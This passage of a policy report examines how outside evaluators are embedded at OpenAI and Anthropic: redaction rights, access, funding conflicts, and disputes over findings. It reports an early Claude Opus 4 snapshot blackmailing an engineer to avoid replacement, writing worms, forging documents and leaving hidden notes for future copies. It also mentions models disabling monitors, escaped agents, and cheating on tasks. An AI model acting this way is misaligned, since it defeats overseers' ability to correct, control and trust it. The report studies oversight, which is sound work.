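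METR's rights are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. This prevents the company from adding a new reason for secrecy after reading an embarrassing finding. The clearest gap is that METR cannot see the model architecture by default. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

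OpenAI can ask for much broader redactions. It receives Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so it is hard to tell from this wording what OpenAI will cut. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

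Apollo's terms are more specific. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

This arrangement protects an evaluator's conclusion better than the evidence for it. For example, Apollo might report that a model had tried to disable a monitor, but OpenAI might remove the number of runs and the circumstances. Readers would know that an outside group had found a failure, but not whether it happened in 2 runs out of 10 or 2 out of 10,000.

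The most severe restriction applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one. It can tell OpenAI what it finds but may not publish any results about these models, even if one deceives its overseers in every test.

The restriction also hides good results, and OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason not to let outsiders describe products it hasn't announced. But it is most damaging when a model does badly. If OpenAI considers a model too dangerous to release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model stays internal and, under these terms, its results would stay secret. Transluce's public report could therefore give a better impression of OpenAI's models than Transluce's own staff have.

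OpenAI doesn't seem to have imposed the same restriction on everyone. One of Apollo's two planned reports will cover internal deployment, which is hard to discuss without saying something about the models that employees use.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes straight to the committee, so no executive can block a complaint. Unlike the public, the board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model. But the committee is part of the organisation under evaluation, and Transluce mentions no duty for the committee to act or explain itself publicly. Outsiders might never know if the committee read about a serious failure in an internal model and did nothing.

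### What employees may tell an evaluator

Employees can tell evaluators where to look and what the records leave out, but only if they feel safe enough to talk. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

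OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the violations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Journal reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It also called the matter a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

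The three researchers allege that the company's reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

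OpenAI does not seem to have published any details that would let an outsider judge which account is right, but in both, contact with an outside safety organisation seems to have played a part in the dismissals. The researchers warned in an open letter that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That effect does not depend on which side is right, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot easily tell how to avoid doing it.

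The letter urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed. Balesni and Korbak had worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR about five weeks later, but it covered a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

OpenAI approves in advance which of its employees Apollo's staff may speak with. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

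A list of approved employees may reassure the people on it, because they know the company has allowed them to talk, but it does little to help someone who has found a problem that managers would rather hide, since the managers would learn about the conversation before it started. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees can apparently treat METR's team much as they would colleagues who work on alignment risks.

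Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations on an employee's word alone. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was down for ten days during training, Apollo can ask OpenAI for a company attestation or verify this independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the outage and Apollo cannot find evidence of it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

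Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer could be mistaken. But OpenAI has influence over both ways of getting it, since it can decline to confirm a detail itself and it controls access to the logs. If it declines, a reader would not know whether the engineer was wrong, the detail was a trade secret, or the monitor really had been down.

### Whether access was "employee-like"

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Many outside researchers concluded the same about the whole OpenAI program. Von Arx objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

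In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools, much as the company's own researchers on the same topics do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The article also objects that OpenAI could offer each evaluator different terms. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote supports its criticism.

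OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said evaluators would get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed.

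The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start with a pilot, but Altman could have known that standards were lacking when he made his promise. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the program plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He is still glad the program exists, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to create it. That seems fair, since unreleased checkpoints, training data and raw reasoning are valuable evidence even if evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages.

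Evaluators with full access would have too much to read. Anthropic's search for escaped agents, for example, covered 9.2 million flagged transcripts. METR's six employees would need almost 13 years to get through them, spending a minute on each and working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on AI to do much of the reading.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents for analysis and acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator with unlimited access could still overlook a failure in the transcripts it received.

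### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, sets out five conditions. At that point the companies had announced little about their terms for embedding evaluators. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio. They signed in a personal capacity, but the letter still partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

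Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent" and have full editorial control. They should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to meeting these standards. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but it cannot publish freely. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval. Faculty's work at Anthropic is a large commercial partnership, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

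The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where their conclusions differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen several evaluators. Anthropic's cover biology as well as alignment, while OpenAI's first assessments all concentrate on alignment and safeguards, and none mainly tests whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking. Differences between the conclusions of OpenAI's evaluators may also be hard to interpret. If Apollo finds subversion and METR does not, the reason could be that they examined different models with different access.

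The Forum's transparency condition would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The narrow categories in METR's agreement with Anthropic seem compatible with that, depending on what they are. OpenAI's right to request the redaction of "other non-public information" goes well beyond what the Forum would allow, and the bar on publishing results about internal-only models is not a redaction. Transluce meets other parts of the condition. It has published its terms, will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and can speak directly to the board's committee. The Forum also wants a time limit on redaction, because a company could otherwise delay a report until the model was obsolete.

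Protection from retaliation gets less attention in the agreements. The Forum wants evaluators to be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident of their funding even if they reach unflattering conclusions. Transluce's published terms include no promise about lawsuits. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, so it can't cut off funding, but it could refuse the fuller assessment that the two intend to carry out in early 2027, since they have not settled the details. SecureBio is in a similar position, because Anthropic will consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Even if neither company makes a threat, an evaluator could notice that a favorable report might help it get further work or access.

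Finally, the Forum asks that evaluators have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. It allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, but it excludes model architecture, which the Forum's exceptions do not cover. The agreements at OpenAI do not meet this condition.

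### What the evaluators have reported

As of early December, none of the embedded evaluators appears to have published a report on these assessments. METR's team at Anthropic started only in about mid-October. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will end in January, and Apollo's four months will run until about mid-March if they began when OpenAI announced the agreement. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, but it predates the current arrangement.

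Apollo's reports may be the most likely to establish a clear failure, because Apollo is testing four definite claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

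One well-documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use. If Apollo finds no attempts, it will probably be able to say only that there were none in the records it saw. If Apollo does refute one of the claims, OpenAI will still decide what to do about it.

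## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI chose the four organisations assessing its models, and Anthropic chose Accenture, METR and SecureBio. An evaluator that upsets either company risks losing future access or, in Accenture's case, money. These risks can change a finding even if everyone is honest.

### How a finding can bend without fraud

Testing a model involves many choices with no single right answer. For example, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator that wants to keep a client happy can settle each doubtful choice in the client's favour, put a little less effort into elicitation, or call a worrying result inconclusive. It can do all of this without making a false statement, and it may not notice the pattern.

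One reason to please a client is the hope of repeat business. An evaluator might make $1 million a year in profit from one developer, which has a 90 percent chance of renewing the contract each year. The evaluator can then expect 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine, more years of work. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60 percent, and later renewals go back to 90 percent, the expected number falls to 0.6 × (1 + 9), or six. Even if the developer makes no threat, the report costs the evaluator $3 million in expected profit.

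Some evidence of this effect comes from credit ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

An evaluator may also sell the developer other services. The standard cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. One case can't show how much the consulting fees mattered, because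 an auditor that sells only audits still has a reason to keep a large client. But consulting income gives the auditor more to lose if the client leaves.

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Many people with the right skills used to work for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that these former employees often can't sell their shares until some time after leaving. Someone who still holds shares in a developer would lose money if a finding of failure delayed its next model. Others may hope to work for the developer later and would rather not be known there for holding up a release.

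The developer's choice of evaluator can also bias a result, even if every evaluator is impartial. Suppose a model's true success rate at some attack is 10 percent, and five honest evaluators with different methods would get estimates that vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates would be about 6.5 percent on average, or 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate. A developer that could predict from past reports which evaluator would give the lowest estimate could hire it and make the model look safer. In practice it could predict this only roughly, so the bias would be smaller.

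### Unpaid evaluators still need access

An evaluator is financially independent if its income does not depend on the developer. Refusing the developer's payment secures this, but not operational independence, which means being able to choose its methods, get the access it needs and publish what it finds.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic still had an opportunity to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, which METR itself disclosed. Anthropic may only have corrected errors and removed confidential details, but it could not have edited the summary at all if the evaluator had needed nothing from it.

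Losing access can hurt an evaluator more than losing a fee. A nonprofit with other donors can survive without one client's money, but it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. If it publishes harsh findings and the developer doesn't invite it back, its staff lose the models they study, and donors may wonder what they are paying for. Wanting to keep access can therefore discourage harsh findings, just as wanting to renew a paid contract can.

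### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Measuring how much a payment arrangement biases an auditor's findings is hard because someone has to know the truth independently. Duflo and colleagues measured this bias in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The rules were meant to prevent abuse. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

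Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some people told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements at the usual price.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new arrangement.

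| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the back-checks |

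To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant the readings matched, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors got the highest fee, which kept average pay at 45,000 rupees.

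Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the usual arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

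The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80 percent but did not eliminate them. A suspicious number of particle readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the plant did not pay them. Changing the incentives was therefore enough to change much of what auditors reported, without replacing bad auditors with good ones. This counts against the view, which the researchers cite from earlier psychological work, that auditors cannot be impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

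Plants under the new arrangement responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

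The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. They found signs that pay for accuracy helped, because the pollution reported under the new arrangement jumped when that pay began. This evidence is weaker, since every plant in the group got the change at the same time. They also argue that some parts would do little alone. A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one even if the money comes from a central pool, and an auditor with a generous fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody checks its readings.

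### What carries over to AI

The basic conflict is the same when an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator. The experiment suggests that professional rules and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to overcome it. It also suggests that if an evaluation costs less than the work it is supposed to include, someone has probably skipped part of that work.

But pollution has an agreed measure. The limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and back-checkers measured at the same point in the plant, with the same equipment and standard procedures. The median back-check took place 10 days after the audit. If the auditor reported 140 milligrams and the college found 300, there was a good chance that the auditor had made up the number or measured badly.

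Two honest evaluators of an AI model can easily disagree by that much because they used different tools, budgets or scoring rules. Paying them to agree with a back-check could then lead them to copy the back-checker's method, even if their own was better at finding dangers. This wasn't a problem in Gujarat, where the researchers wanted auditors to copy the standard method.

A second organisation could check the repeatable parts of an AI evaluation by rescoring a random sample of stored transcripts under the same rules, or by rerunning some of the tasks on the same version of the model. This would catch an evaluator that ignored unfavourable transcripts or scored them too leniently. Someone would also have to review the evaluation's design, because these checks would not reveal that the evaluator had chosen an easy test.

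The number of evaluations also affects how likely an evaluator is to be checked. An audit team in Gujarat that visited 15 plants three times a year and measured eight pollutants at each would produce 360 readings, and back-checkers would repeat about 70 of them. If an AI evaluator produces three reports a year and each has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 percent. A scheme for frontier AI could check every important report because there are so few.

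Random assignment is harder for AI evaluators than for auditors in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and hundreds of similar plants. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming or for help with biological weapons, and some of them already work with the developer in question. Excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave no one to assign.

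Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the plants feared the regulator, which had cut off utilities to about 10 percent of them at least once in the year before the study. No authority routinely imposes a comparable penalty on AI developers whose systems fail a safety evaluation, so more honest findings might not change their behaviour as much.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

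Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest case of a developer paying its own evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times, it said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

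Anthropic and Accenture also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, they formed a joint business group to sell and deploy Claude at large companies. TechInformed reported that the group would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of Accenture's developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers.

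Accenture buys Claude, helps sell it, and is paid to look for its failures. Even if Accenture were only a customer, it would be hard to call its evaluations third-party in ISO's sense. A company that relies on Claude Code has good reason to want it to be safe, so a customer's interest isn't necessarily bad. But Accenture also advises other companies to use Claude, and a report that Claude had failed could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients.

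However, Accenture is a huge company that could afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fees, whereas many specialist evaluators are small. Anthropic also says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will be useful, which seems true for some kinds of failure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators.

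Working for several developers would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but might not remove its conflict of interest. Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Accenture evaluated both companies, it might have no reason to favour one over the other, but it would still make money from the success of both.

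### Evaluators that refuse payment

METR takes no money from AI companies, either for its risk assessments or as donations. It also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals and some government sources, including support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months.

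METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying. But the roughly $400,000 in API credits it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack is less than 1 percent of $71 million, so METR could probably buy the tokens for several such investigations if it had to. It can get OpenAI's internal transcripts only if OpenAI agrees to share them, so its dependence on access is the more serious problem. Transluce, which OpenAI does not pay either, also depends on OpenAI for access.

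Refusing payment is also expensive. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff. Donors have to replace the income METR turns down, so an evaluator can follow its example only as long as it has rich donors.

Other organisations think payment can be compatible with independence. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as in more established industries. This argument has some merit, because charities that pay for safety tests cover part of a developer's cost of bringing a product to market, and the number of tests then depends on what donors are willing to give. But paying evaluators does not settle who should choose them or who should hand over the money.

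Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes paid work from developers and lists it publicly. It has worked for OpenAI on developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and on auditing its data. It has also evaluated a Google DeepMind system on the same benchmark. Readers can use the list to take these relationships into account, but they can't tell from it whether the money changed a particular result.

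### Shared funders and staff

Critics also object to ties other than payments from the developer. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends this criticism to the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. His examples of these links include a METR board member who was also a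 founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another forum member, who previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that directs donors' money.

He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities funded by their investors paid for groups called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect them. Most people would probably hesitate to call those groups independent.

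Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have transferred their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks these replies don't address the problem, because the public has to trust the whole structure, whatever the motives of the people in it. METR's answer to Sacks has the same weakness, because a rule against gifts from developers and their staff does not obviously cover an outside investor, and METR's list of supporters includes Longview's pooled funds.

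He makes a stronger case that the evaluators are connected than he does for how this changes their findings. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer good news about Claude, but a donor who fears that AI will destroy humanity might prefer evaluators who find danger. Many donors to AI safety have the second motive, and some may have both, so their influence could lead to false fails as well as false passes. A donor also usually has less control over a particular report than a client does, because the donor doesn't choose which model to test or what the evaluator can see.

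The connections matter most when several evaluators agree. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If they share a founder's ideas, train their staff in the same places and use the same methods, both could miss it nearly 20 percent of the time. Agreement between METR and Transluce would then be weaker evidence than it appears, even if nobody at either organisation had a financial interest in the answer. A developer that wanted a more convincing second opinion would need an evaluator with different funders and ways of thinking.

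### Comparing the remedies

Reformers have proposed several ways to weaken these pressures, most of which deal with only one or two of them.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled levy on developers | The developer's control over an evaluator's fees | The industry's shared interest in lenient evaluators |
| Government funding | Dependence on developers and private donors | Political pressure and uncertain budgets |
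| Assignment by a third party | The search for a lenient evaluator | The small number of qualified evaluators |
| Rotation | Long dependence on one client | The developer's choice of the next evaluator |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job with the developer | The organisation's own need for money and access |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a pooled fund. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large listed US companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer would pay the same amount whatever the evaluators found.

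A voluntary fund would be much weaker than a compulsory one, because a developer that disliked the findings could stop contributing. The fund's managers would then have a reason to keep developers happy, so the conflict of interest would move from the evaluator to the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund with its members' money. This would be quick, but it would let developers influence the rules on who counts as a qualified evaluator. The fund's board would need enough members who don't represent developers to resist that influence, and Koivula and Tlaie do want the fund to consult civil society.

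How much evaluators are paid matters, as well as who pays them. The researchers in Gujarat raised the fee to cover the real cost of an audit. At the old fee, even an honest auditor would have had to skip measurements. If a fund paid AI evaluators a flat fee based on the cost of a cheap automated test, they would probably run only that kind of test.

Governments can pay evaluators from taxes, as Britain and the EU already do for METR on a small scale. This removes the developers' influence over the money, but governments have their own interests. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed or may use their models itself, and it may cut the evaluator's budget after an election. Several funders with different interests would be safer than one, and public funding could support areas that private donors neglect.

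In 2008, New York's attorney general tried a narrower approach with credit rating agencies, reaching an agreement that required clients to pay them upfront. Duflo and colleagues mention it among several reforms that, in their view, did not fundamentally change auditors' incentives. Upfront payment stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the client can still hire a different agency next time.

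Rotation has a similar weakness. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to change after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the UK must. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. An auditor that had to leave one plant could find another, and a reputation for leniency would help. Rotation would probably work better if someone other than the developer chose the replacement.

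Replacing evaluators every three years would also do more harm in AI than in a factory, because evaluators need time to understand a developer's systems. METR's investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit to OpenAI. A developer might welcome a rule that removed its most experienced critics. Having each new evaluator work alongside the old one for a few months could reduce the loss of knowledge.

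A cooling-off rule might bar an evaluator's staff from joining a developer for a year after assessing it, and bar the developer's former employees from assessing it until they had sold their shares. The second restriction is easier to adopt because the evaluator can assign someone else. The first would make it harder to recruit people who could work for a developer immediately, and METR already has to compete for them. An evaluator could apply the rule only to the few people who sign off on a finding and pay them for accepting it.

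Assignment by a third party does the most to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, so it works well with pooled or public funding. The assignment doesn't have to be fully random. An independent body could exclude organisations with conflicts of interest, choose among the remaining qualified ones, and assign a second evaluator to check the most important results. Because there are so few evaluators, the body might also have to pay to train new ones, which Gujarat did not have to do.

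None of these remedies gives the evaluator access to the model. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this and want evaluators to have sufficient access, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Without such rules, a developer could give an evaluator only one week with the model, even if a public fund had assigned the evaluator at random and paid it generously for five years.

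## Cases in which evaluators and developers read the evidence differently

An outside evaluator with good access and its own funding can still disagree with the developer about what the evidence means. Four cases since 2025 have enough public documentation to compare the two sides. They may not be typical, because an evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish might have to keep a disagreement private.

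### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for signs that it would commit sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied (Fortune, 2025). Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version publicly or internally, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

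In Apollo's tests, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Axios quoted Apollo's sentence about this without its ending. The full sentence, in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, adds that the attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Apollo therefore objected to what the model was willing to do.

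Anthropic made the advice public in its *System Card* (2025). It did not dispute Apollo's account of the snapshot's behavior, but explained that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) far too readily. In many of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and the model did. Anthropic said that it had since largely fixed this problem and that Apollo's scenarios were artificial.

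Obedience to the prompt is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the scheming. Apollo found that the scheming became less common when the prompt no longer demanded it, but did not disappear.

Anthropic acknowledged problems with Opus 4's behavior. In one of its own tests, the model learned from fictional emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model started with less drastic efforts, then tried several times to blackmail him. The company did not run Apollo's tests on the released version, but inferred from related tests that this version behaved much like Anthropic's other recent models.

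A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to test the final model after receiving such advice, but thought it far worse that other companies did not admit such risks at all.

*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that an auditor who finds many obvious faults has little time left to look for subtle ones, and that the snapshot's obedience could have hidden other causes of the same behaviour. Fixing the obedience would then have left those causes in place, and nobody outside Anthropic had looked for them again. The post still agrees that Claude 4 was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe, especially with the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied as a precaution.

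Anthropic technically followed Apollo's advice, because it released a later version than the one Apollo had tested. It remained unclear how far Apollo's finding applied to that version. Repeating Apollo's tests could have settled much of this, but Anthropic decided that its own tests were enough.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports record more agreement. A risk report is a written argument, so a reviewer can accept its conclusion while rejecting some of the reasoning.

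The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic wrote it as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report puts the risk of the models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts to review, and METR agreed with its assessment of the risk (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

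METR attached important warnings to this agreement. It could not verify all the facts behind Anthropic's reasoning and had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith. It also thought its procedure would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review, and it expected the report's methods to become inadequate as models learned to subvert tests and safeguards.

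In 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated February 11, and then a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) reviewed both and seems to have accepted the overall conclusion again. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but identified places where more analysis would help. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if any other changes affected its opinions.

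METR worked from the unredacted text, and its reviews discuss what Anthropic planned to redact from the public version. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell readers whether the missing passages matter to the conclusion. Without such a reviewer, readers cannot know whether the missing text is a harmless trade secret or the weakest part of the argument.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on risks from automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the survey evidence for this because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI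 might speed up AI research before automating all of it.

A company that looks only for full automation of research could miss a fivefold acceleration. If AI did 80 percent of the work on a project almost instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their usual pace, the project would take about a fifth of the time, even though AI had not fully automated it.

METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on April 27 and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR told readers to refer to the original. This is good practice, because a review of the corrected report alone could hide weaknesses the reviewer had found.

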